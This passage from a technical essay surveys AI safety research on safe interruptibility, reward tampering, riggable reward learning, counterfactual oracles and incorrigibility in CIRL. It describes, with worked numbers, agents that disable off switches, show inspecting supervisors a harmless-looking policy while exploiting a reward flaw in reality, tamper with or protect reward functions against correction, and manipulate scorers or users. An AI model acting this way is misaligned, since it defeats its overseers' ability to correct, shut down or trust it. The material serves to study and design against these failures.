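Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose α is 0.3 and both tables start with the correct values for a world without interruptions. Taking a is worth 2 in either state. Taking b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 in state 1 and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 in state 2. The agent takes a in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where the person makes it take b.

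Q-learning uses the highest entry for state 2, which is still 2. Its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate for a in state 1 stays at 2. Sarsa uses the entry for b, the action that actually came next. Its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the estimate falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.85. This is below the 1.9 for b, so after a single override the Sarsa agent prefers to stay in state 1. Q-learning does learn from the forced action, but only that b in state 2 is worth 1, which is true and does not change the entry for a.

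Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn the value of the best policy while following another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it follows, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually settles on the actions it rates highest. They also prove that standard Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weaker sense. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, samples a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed. In the example, the agent's own policy would nearly always pick a in state 2, so the target is nearly always 2.

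Armstrong observed that off-policy learners need no corrective reward for a change of policy, and the same numbers show why. The Q-learning agent's valuation is 2 with or without the override. The Sarsa agent would need a corrective reward of 1 at each override, which is the difference between its entries for a and b in state 2.

Q-learning needs a world with a limited number of states in which the agent can recover from any mistake. Orseau and Armstrong therefore extend the result to an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. The guarantee holds only in the weaker sense, and the proof requires θ to grow slowly, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). After a million steps, the agent still ignores about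 one press in fourteen. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can grow faster.

They also don't settle how to handle interruptions that the agent should plan for. If someone switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. It won't do this if it plans as though the interruption will never come.

### How other learning algorithms respond

An interruption is one of several ways an agent may end up doing something other than what it chose. A safety filter may block an action, or damage to a motor may distort it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes all these cases by adding one function to a Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also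 covers a supervisor who inspects the policy and intervenes if something in it looks wrong.

An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can move to states where they are less likely, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it can adopt a policy that doesn't trigger them, for example one that looks harmless when the supervisor inspects it.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment where both were possible. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the task and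 the agent receives −3.

All 100 training runs gave the same policies. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment:

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
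| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. Like Q-learning, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified an action, so the supervisor catches it repeatedly. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version, takes into account that the supervisor will abort the task in reality and so avoids going there, but it assumes that the action it is currently choosing will go through. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward. They produced a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, where an honest policy would average only 1.8.

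Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument when someone is watching during training and can correct the reward function. But making the flaw obvious gives no protection if the supervisor later leaves, because these agents have learned to exploit it at every opportunity.

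The results also show that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on which equation each algorithm solves in the limit, and in particular on whether the executed action enters into it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, had attributed the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. The collection also lists policy gradient methods, which include PPO, among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible without a modification. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether all algorithms that search directly for a policy could easily be made safe.

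Ignoring modifications has a price, which showed up when Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms in two environments from that collection. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so that it has trouble reaching the goal. Langlois and Everitt made the grid smaller and biased the drunken moves away from the goal to make the task easier to learn. They found:

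| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right, because each one either takes modifications into account in both cases or ignores them in both. (The Virtual Sarsa runs also fluctuated late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.) The designers can get both right by treating the two cases differently. If the agent records the action it chose rather than the one it carried out, its stumbling becomes part of how the world responds to its choices, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends only on the agent's choice in the current state. The designers also have to know in advance which modifications the agent should ignore and which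 it should avoid.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

So far, only the agent's actions changed, while its reward function stayed the same. If an agent can also tamper with its reward function, Q-learning alone doesn't prevent it from doing so. On the board with the rocks and the diamond, a Q-learning agent learns from the rewards it observes, and these go up when it flips the diamond parameter, so it would learn to flip the parameter like any other standard agent.

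According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, when he designed the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* describes it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Since the program can also rewrite its utility function, it matters which utility function is used to judge usefulness. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's answer, that a rewrite must be useful "according to the present utility function". Setting the utility to its maximum is then pointless unless it helps with the program's current goal.

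Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimization. A standard agent at time k chooses its actions to maximize

R(S at k+1; θ at k+1) + R(S at k+2; θ at k+2) + … + R(S at m; θ at m),

where S is the state, θ now stands for the parameters of the reward function and m is the last step. It scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force by then. A current-reward agent maximizes

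R(S at k+1; θ at k) + R(S at k+2; θ at k) + … + R(S at m; θ at k).

The agent predicts the same kind of future states but scores all of them with the reward function it has at time k. It can no longer influence that function, because the function was in place before the agent acted.

To plan this way, an agent needs a model that predicts future states and a reward function it can apply to states that haven't occurred. Many learning algorithms have neither and only receive a numerical reward after each step.

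On the board, the change of objective removes the reason to flip the diamond parameter. A standard agent benefits from the flip because having both rocks and the diamond in the goal area then earns 3 a step. Under the starting reward function, that arrangement is worth only 1 a step and the two rocks alone are worth 2, so flipping the parameter and bringing in the diamond is worse than bringing in only the rocks.

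Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that scores the future with its future utility function gets this total by typing the command, whatever happens on the chessboard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic and prove that this change is always optimal for it. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep collecting utility, and might be hard to stop.

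If the program scores the future with its current utility function and predicts how the command would affect its play, it doesn't type the command, because its later self would accept any move and win fewer games. But it might still hack the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, since this falsifies the utility function's input without changing the function itself.

### Considering or ignoring later changes

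A current-reward agent may get a new reward function at every step, and its objective changes each time. It could push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, push them out again to make room for the diamond. This is called time-inconsistency. The agent can respond to it in two ways, depending on what it assumes about its own later actions.

A change-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in force by then. To find its best action, it has to work backward from the end of the episode. It works out what it would do at the last step under each possible reward function, uses this to work out what it would do at the step before, and so on back to the present. At each step, it scores the outcome with the function in force at that step. A change-ignoring agent instead looks for the plan that scores best under its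 present reward function and assumes that it will carry out the whole plan. If its reward function later changes, it makes a new plan in the same way. Its program is simpler because it doesn't need to predict future reward functions.

The earlier numbers for an episode of 100 steps on the board show how the agents differ. The rocks or the diamond alone again take 10 steps, and the flip with everything brought in takes 20. Suppose that 5 of those 20 go on the detour to the parameter tile. At the start, the three agents then expect the following totals:

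| First move | Standard agent | Change-considering agent | Change-ignoring agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go around the user | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Pass the user | 90 | −90 | 180 |
| Flip the diamond parameter | 240 | 80 | 170 |

The change-considering agent predicts that it would bring in the diamond after visiting the user. Its present reward function penalizes this by 1 a step, so it expects −90. After flipping a parameter tile, it would bring in everything, which its present function scores at 1 a step for 80 steps. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks for the whole episode, as Everitt and colleagues describe. Avoiding the user is still a form of tampering, because the agent does it to avoid correction.

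The change-ignoring agent expects to keep gathering rocks whatever happens to its reward function, so passing the user doesn't change the total reward it expects, and the flip would only take up time. On the board that Everitt and colleagues use, the direct route to the goal area leads past the user. The agent takes this route, receives the correct reward function and gathers the diamond as intended.

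The good result depends partly on where the user stands. If the user stood in a far corner, a detour of even one step would reduce the change-ignoring agent's reward by 2, so it would never go there. The agent accepts correction if it happens to receive it, but doesn't seek it out.

The agent that avoids the user illustrates a well-known argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicts that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because a system that keeps its goal is more likely to achieve it. The argument assumes that the system foresees how a change of goal would affect its later actions and judges those actions by its current goal. It doesn't apply to a hedonistic agent, which doesn't judge later actions by its current goal, or to a change-ignoring agent, which doesn't foresee the effect of the change.

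Causal influence diagrams show the same thing without numbers. For a change-considering agent, a path leads from its present action to the later reward function, then to its later action, the state of the world, and the reward as calculated by its present reward function. The agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to influence the later reward function. In the diagram of a change-ignoring agent's objective, the present reward function also determines the later actions, so no path leads from the later reward function to the reward.

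### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues state in Claim 2 that the only instrumental goal change-considering agents have for the reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it here means that whatever is optimal for the later function is also optimal for the present one, so the agent may make changes that don't affect what it should do. In Claim 3, they state that change-ignoring agents have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function at all. Both claims depend on assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows that must be missing from the diagram.

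**The reward function is private.** It must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function, since an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that the agent is inclined to cooperate. For example, a trading partner may deal only with agents whose reward function penalizes breaking a contract. If a deal is worth more to the agent than the freedom to break it, the agent does better by adding the penalty, even as judged by its current reward function. Both claims need this assumption because even an agent that ignores changes in its own later behavior can foresee how the new function will affect the partner.

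**The reward function is uninformative.** Seeing the later reward function must not help the agent predict how the world will develop. Suppose a user checks the weather forecast and gives the warehouse robot a function that rewards indoor work when rain is expected. The robot can then learn the forecast by getting the user to update its reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case in which an agent tampers because the user's reaction may reveal something useful. Only Claim 2 needs this assumption, because a change-ignoring agent plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

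**The reward function is state-based.** The present function's score for a future time must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force then. Well-meaning designers could easily break this assumption by making the reward function penalize any change to itself. Suppose they add a penalty of 5 for every step on which a parameter differs from its starting value. This deters the agent from visiting the parameter tiles, but a visit to the user now also incurs a penalty of 5 per step, so even a change-ignoring agent goes around the user. Everitt, Filan and colleagues advise against such penalties because some changes are beneficial, such as one that makes the program run faster, and it may be hard to write a function that allows only those. They also prove that a change-considering agent doesn't need the penalty to avoid harmful changes.

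Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many situations won't fully satisfy the assumptions, and they recommend judging case by case how far they hold. The privacy assumption is perhaps the hardest to guarantee, since an agent's developers usually know its reward function and treat the agent accordingly.

### When indifference is the hazard

The 2016 paper examined whether the same two kinds of agent, if able to change themselves, would do so in ways that harm their original goals. Its "realistic" agents are the change-considering ones, and its "ignorant" agents plan as though self-modification had no effect on their later actions. In the model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy that the agent will use at the next step.

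Theorem 15 states that an ignorant agent values two policies equally if they act identically on the world and differ only in one self-modification. This is because the agent predicts its future actions from its present policy, so the modification changes neither the actions it predicts nor the utility it assigns to them. Making the modification and not making it are therefore both optimal. The agent may switch to a policy with arbitrarily bad results because its objective doesn't penalize the switch.

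Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock, which they count as a self-modification. Suppose a shortcut over the rocks would save the rover a little energy but scramble its control program. A rover that ignores changes to its policy expects to drive just as well afterward, so it takes the shortcut to save the energy. The agents that drank the whisky made the same mistake when they collected the small reward and planned the rest of the route as though they would be sober.

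For realistic agents, by contrast, the paper's Theorem 16 shows that if the initial policy is optimal for the initial utility function, every policy the agent switches to will also choose optimal actions by that function in every situation the agent actually reaches. This is stronger than the corresponding result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified and requires a strict gain before the agent changes itself. That weaker result would also hold for ignorant agents, because staying the same is always one of their optimal choices, but the harm comes from their other choices, which they rate equally good.

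But Theorem 16 assumes perfect rationality and an agent that knows how each action would change it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the result fails without the first assumption. In agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future incorrectly, self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that started out aligned can gradually become misaligned. A change-considering agent is therefore protected only from harmful changes that it can predict correctly.

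Even a perfectly rational agent of this kind will resist its designers' attempts to fix its initial utility function if that function is wrong. If it is supposed to learn its goals over time by updating the function, it will have an incentive to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

### Protection or correction

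Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on the situation. A change-considering agent protects its reward function from both accidents and its users, while a change-ignoring agent lets its users change the function but doesn't protect it from anything else.

Ignoring possible changes to the reward function can lose a lot of intended reward. Suppose the agent on the board already has the correct reward function, and there is a 10% chance that a fault will soon switch both parameters back to their wrong values. Without the fault, the agent brings in the diamond and earns an intended reward of 90 over the episode. After the fault, it would gather rocks, for an intended reward of −180. The fault would therefore reduce the intended reward by 270, so a 10% chance of it means an expected loss of 27. A change-considering agent would give up 5 to prevent the fault. A change-ignoring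 agent wouldn't give up anything, because it expects to go on gathering the diamond either way. Nor would it give up anything to stop an attacker from replacing its reward function, and after a successful attack it would work for the new function as competently as it did for the old one.

Someone else then has to protect the reward function. The agent has no motive to get past the protection, which makes this easier, but it may still damage the function as a side effect of its work. The designers could try to make the agent consider some changes and ignore others, as with the off switch and the whisky. They would then have to tell it which changes are legitimate, and it could gain by making an illegitimate change look legitimate, or the reverse.

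Agents of both designs also judge the future by their current reward function, which is questionable when people's preferences change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies settings in which an AI system can influence the preferences it is meant to serve. It compares eight plausible objectives and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Everitt and colleagues assume a single intended task that stays fixed, so their claims don't settle which of a person's changing preferences an agent should serve.

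## Rewards tied to events the agent cannot rig

A change-ignoring agent accepts a correction if it receives one, but won't make any effort to get one. Designers often want more. They may want the reward to depend on something nobody knows yet, such as a person's verdict on the work, and want the agent to plan for that verdict. But the agent can often influence the verdict too, and if flattering the judge is easier than doing the work, the reward encourages flattery. Several methods therefore tie the reward to a related event whose probability the agent can't change.

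### Learning a reward function or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. They describe the learning process by P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function given a complete history h of actions and observations. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor".

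Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It will ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable.

A process is unriggable if, after any history, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. (Averaging two reward functions means averaging the rewards they give each history.) If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the expected reward function is half the banker's plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. For a single event, the definition requires only that, after any history, the agent's choice of policy cannot change the event's expected probability.

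An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment determines the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Writing μ for an environment, the condition is

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact about the world. The process fails the condition if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, but they can't both be right.

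Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse in Theorem 4. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behavior. The counterpart may use strange reward functions. In the career example, the reward function for the world where both parents say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor one.

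An agent can still abuse an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to get a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. The chance of a reward for a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Theorem 4 applies to this game too, so some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behavior. Even uninfluenceability therefore protects the designers only if the environment determines the reward function as they intended.

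Under a riggable process, the best policy can also be certain to do worse than some other policy by every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. By Proposition 6, this cannot happen under an unriggable process. By Theorem 7, it happens under any riggable process if one replaces the candidate reward functions with suitable others.

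Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid. Money lies directly north of the agent and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move costs 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody gets the average of the two reward functions. They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They scored both agents by the mother's answer:

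| Possible answers | What the standard agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

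When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent knows what answer it would get and avoids asking. Without an answer, it expects a reward of 4.9, which is half of 10, minus the penalty for one move. In the first row, it goes to the mother only to get an answer it can already predict. The scoring favors the counterfactual agent, since the mother's answer defines both that agent's reward function and the score. Still, refusing to ask and asking pointlessly would be faults by any standard.

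### The wristband robot

The robot at the concert venue can also rig the event its reward depends on, because it gives out the wristbands that later earn it a reward at the bar. Its expected reward per visitor is 149/300 if it judges by appearance, which is right two times in three, and 99/100 if it gives everyone a wristband. The human's occasional checks hardly matter, since the penalties average only 1/300 per visitor in the first case and 1/200 in the second.

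The robot nearly doubles its reward by raising the probability of a wristband from 1/2 to 199/200. A corrective payment would prevent this by canceling the income from the bar. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe two ways to keep some of that income while making it depend on something the robot can't rig.

Their policy counterfactual asks what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. Here the default is to check every ID. The reward at the bar no longer depends on whether a visitor has a wristband, but on whether the visitor would have one under that default. With X for the original event, s for the starting state, h for the history so far and π₀ for the default policy, the new event Y has probability

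P(Y | h) = sum over all s of P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀).

An ID check always gives an adult a wristband and never gives one to a minor, so this is the probability that the visitor is an adult. Serving a drink to someone who looks like an adult is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and serving one to someone who doesn't is worth −1/3. Wristbands don't change anyone's age, so handing out extra ones gains the robot nothing and exposes it to more penalties.

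Running the venue by the default would be terrible, with an expected reward of −1 per visitor. The robot never has to follow the default, but it has to know what would happen if it did. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put that in. If it instead has to maximize the one that would have been there if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own is useless, because doing so doesn't help it learn what the envelope would have contained.

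This repair, the policy counterfactual, takes away some of the humans' control. If a manager cuts the wristband off a drunken adult, the robot will still serve that person, because an ID check at the door would have led to a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore don't recommend it when people are meant to direct the agent through the actual event.

Their causal counterfactual keeps that control. It uses two events that the robot can't rig: "the human checked this visitor, who is an adult" and "the human checked this visitor, who is a minor". The reward for a drink is 1 in the first case, -1 in the second and 0 if there was no check. The robot usually doesn't know whether the human checked a visitor, but it can reason from the wristband. The human would have removed a minor's wristband, so if a visitor still has one, any check must have found an adult. If that visitor also looks like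 an adult, the chance that the human checked them is 2/299. The expected reward for a drink is then 2/299, with no risk of a loss. Someone without a wristband can only be a checked minor or an unchecked visitor, so giving them a drink may lose reward and can't earn any.

The robot therefore obeys the wristband at the bar but has no reason to hand out extra ones at the door. Half of the checked visitors are adults, and they all end up with a wristband whatever the robot did, so it expects 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200 from the bar in any case. The difference comes entirely from the penalties at the door. The rules of the example give these totals per visitor:

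| Wristbands for | Original reward | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visitors who look like adults | 0.497 | 0.1667 | 0.0017 |
| Everyone | 0.99 | 0.1633 | 0 |

In general, the probability of each substitute event must be no higher than the lowest probability that any policy could give the corresponding original outcome. Each substitute event must also be statistically independent of the reward attached to it, and at least one of the two must always remain possible. If these conditions hold, then by Theorem 11 the agent acts to maximize the reward for whichever original outcome occurs, once that outcome is settled.

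The rewards are small because they count in only one case in a hundred. If the effort of serving a drink carried a penalty of 0.01, the robot would stop serving, because the reward for serving is only 2/299, which is less than 0.007. The designers could multiply the bar reward by 100 to compensate. The robot must also be unable to affect whom the human checks, which is harder to ensure. If it could distract the human whenever a minor came in, it could rig the two events again.

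### Acting as if an event could never happen

Paying an agent only in some cases also changes what it plans for. Suppose an event Z has a fixed probability q that the agent can't influence. The agent receives a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't. It expects

q × c + (1 − q) × E[R | Z does not happen].

Only the last factor depends on what the agent does. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that Z will never happen, although its beliefs are correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and prove it in Theorem 13. The AI with the blocked shutdown signal accepted bad bets for this reason.

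The result depends on the agent being unable to rig Z. If the agent could change q, it would have a motive to prevent Z or to bring it about, depending on c, just as it does when shutdown has a fixed value.

For the wristband robot, Z can be the event that the human doesn't check. The robot then behaves as though the human checked everyone, and again gives wristbands only to visitors who look like adults. It now loses only 1/100 on average by checking ID itself, because the penalty counts only when the human also checks. But it loses even less, 1/300, by judging on appearance, so it doesn't ask for ID.

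### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the idea to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. It might persuade its users to release it from confinement, or make a prediction that comes true only because people believed it.

In one design, a random mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automated system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. Since the oracle gains nothing when people read its answer, it has no reason to manipulate them.

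The score has to make the honest estimate the best answer. If F is the quantity being estimated and o is the oracle's answer, −(F − o)² works, because its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle receives the score only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, an event called E. Its best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and the oracle can't change that value by answering differently.

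The oracle's prediction can differ from the value users will see, because reading it can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, the company makes 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the oracle predicts 6, and the actual profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was erased before anyone read it, but not when people read it.

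An oracle scored on the answers people read could get a better score by predicting 10.5. The profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the oracle would get a perfect score for a prediction that helped bring about the result. To remove this incentive, the counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy when people read its answers. For some questions, users want the prediction to turn out wrong once they have read it. For example, a warning about a future danger is most useful if people read it and prevent the danger.

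*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result with a twin network, a diagram containing one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so no path leads from the answer through the real world to the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the oracle plans with. Users never lose an answer, but the oracle gets no training data from real erasures.

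The design restricts what people can ask, because the automated system has to be able to judge the answer without a human after an erasure. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Users also shouldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could foresee this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, instead of a world without oracles. The same can happen if someone else runs an oracle on the same question and its erasures come at different times.

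In the forum discussion of the *oracle paper*, a reader asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that people will ignore all its later answers too. The reply was that it would then base every answer on a very unlikely world in which repeated erasures have frustrated users. If one answer in a hundred is erased, ten erasures in a row have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and people in that situation may not behave normally.

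The automated scorer is the weakest part of the design. The design removes the oracle's motive to manipulate readers, but the scorer is part of the reward process, and the oracle still has a motive to manipulate it in an erasure. The scorer therefore still needs a barrier to protect it. A participant in another thread, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, asked how anyone could secure the scorer and the containment against a superintelligent system. The only reply was that a contest then under way was partly about this question.

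### Two agents that learn the intended reward

Everitt and colleagues analyze two agents whose learning process is uninfluenceable. Both can plan for corrections, which a change-ignoring agent can't.

A direct learning agent tries to maximize the intended reward itself, R(S; θ*). It doesn't know θ*, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities on data from the user, such as instructions or demonstrations. The agent can't tamper with θ*, because its actions don't change what the designers intended, but it can influence the data. According to Claim 4, its only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This result requires that the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, that they reveal nothing else about how the world will develop, and that the reward doesn't depend on them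 directly.

On the board with the rocks and the diamond, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes there as soon as possible. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want only the diamond or only the rocks, and that the episode again lasts 100 steps, 10 of which it needs to bring the objects in. If it guesses, it gains or loses the same amount with equal probability and expects 0. If it asks, it expects

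1/2 × 90 + 1/2 × 180 = 135.

Even a 50-step detour would leave it with 60. The direct learner also gains nothing from flipping a parameter tile, since that doesn't change what the user wants.

This agent is easy to program wrongly. Everitt and colleagues warn that if it scores every future with its best estimate of θ* from the data so far, it becomes a change-ignoring agent. Its plans then give no value to the answer it would get from the user. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn in each future it imagines and score that future accordingly.

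The other agent maximizes a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have put in place if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. It predicts what will actually happen under each plan, infers the counterfactual reward function, and uses it to score the predicted outcomes. According to Claim 5, the agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This claim requires the same three assumptions as the claim about change-considering agents, namely that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

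On the board, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user corrects reward functions, it can predict that the user would have set d = +1 and r = −1. It then collects the diamond without visiting the user. Flipping a parameter tile wouldn't help it, because an agent following the safe policy would never have gone near the tile.

### What these agents may still do

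Under both claims, the agents still have a motive to seek information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. In the example, each step saved is worth 1.5, so forcing an answer out of a reluctant user 20 steps sooner would gain the agent 30. Neither of the reward functions the agent is considering has a term for how it treats the user. The designers could add a possible reward function that has one, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

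For direct learning, designers also have to specify the likelihood, the probability of each piece of data given each possible θ*. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes θ* or the intended reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose assuming that the user acts more or less rationally toward the intended goal. But if something has corrupted the data, this assumption no longer describes the data, and an agent that relies on it may mistake a forged instruction for a real one.

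The counterfactual agent avoids the problem if it can learn how the user's updates come about and that process works the same way in both worlds. It instead needs a safe policy that influences the user as little as possible. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

A direct learner ignores a correction if it judges the correction uninformative, which is reasonable when the user has made a mistake but not when the agent's likelihood is wrong. A counterfactual agent ignores a correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the user sees the agent scratching the diamond as it pushes it along, and changes the reward function to stop this. If the agent had stayed next to the user, nobody would have seen a scratch or changed anything, so the agent keeps pushing. It may therefore ignore corrections that people make because of its own behavior, which are often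 the ones they most need it to accept.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to its learning process. It could then plan for corrections without resisting attempts to replace that process. If the learning went wrong, the users could install a process that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the agent into a change-ignoring one. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers would have to work out an unriggable one rigorously in advance. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a program.

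### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved versions of this for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI system tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested what happens if a programmer has made a mistake.

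In his games, an unknown number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action and the system decides. The system has the right formula with probability 90%. Otherwise, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, so the system prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human recommends.

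The faulty system meets θ = 1 in 5% of all cases, which costs the human 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however the human plays. Carey then tried several remedies:

| Design | What the faulty system does when told to shut down | Can the human expect a gain? |
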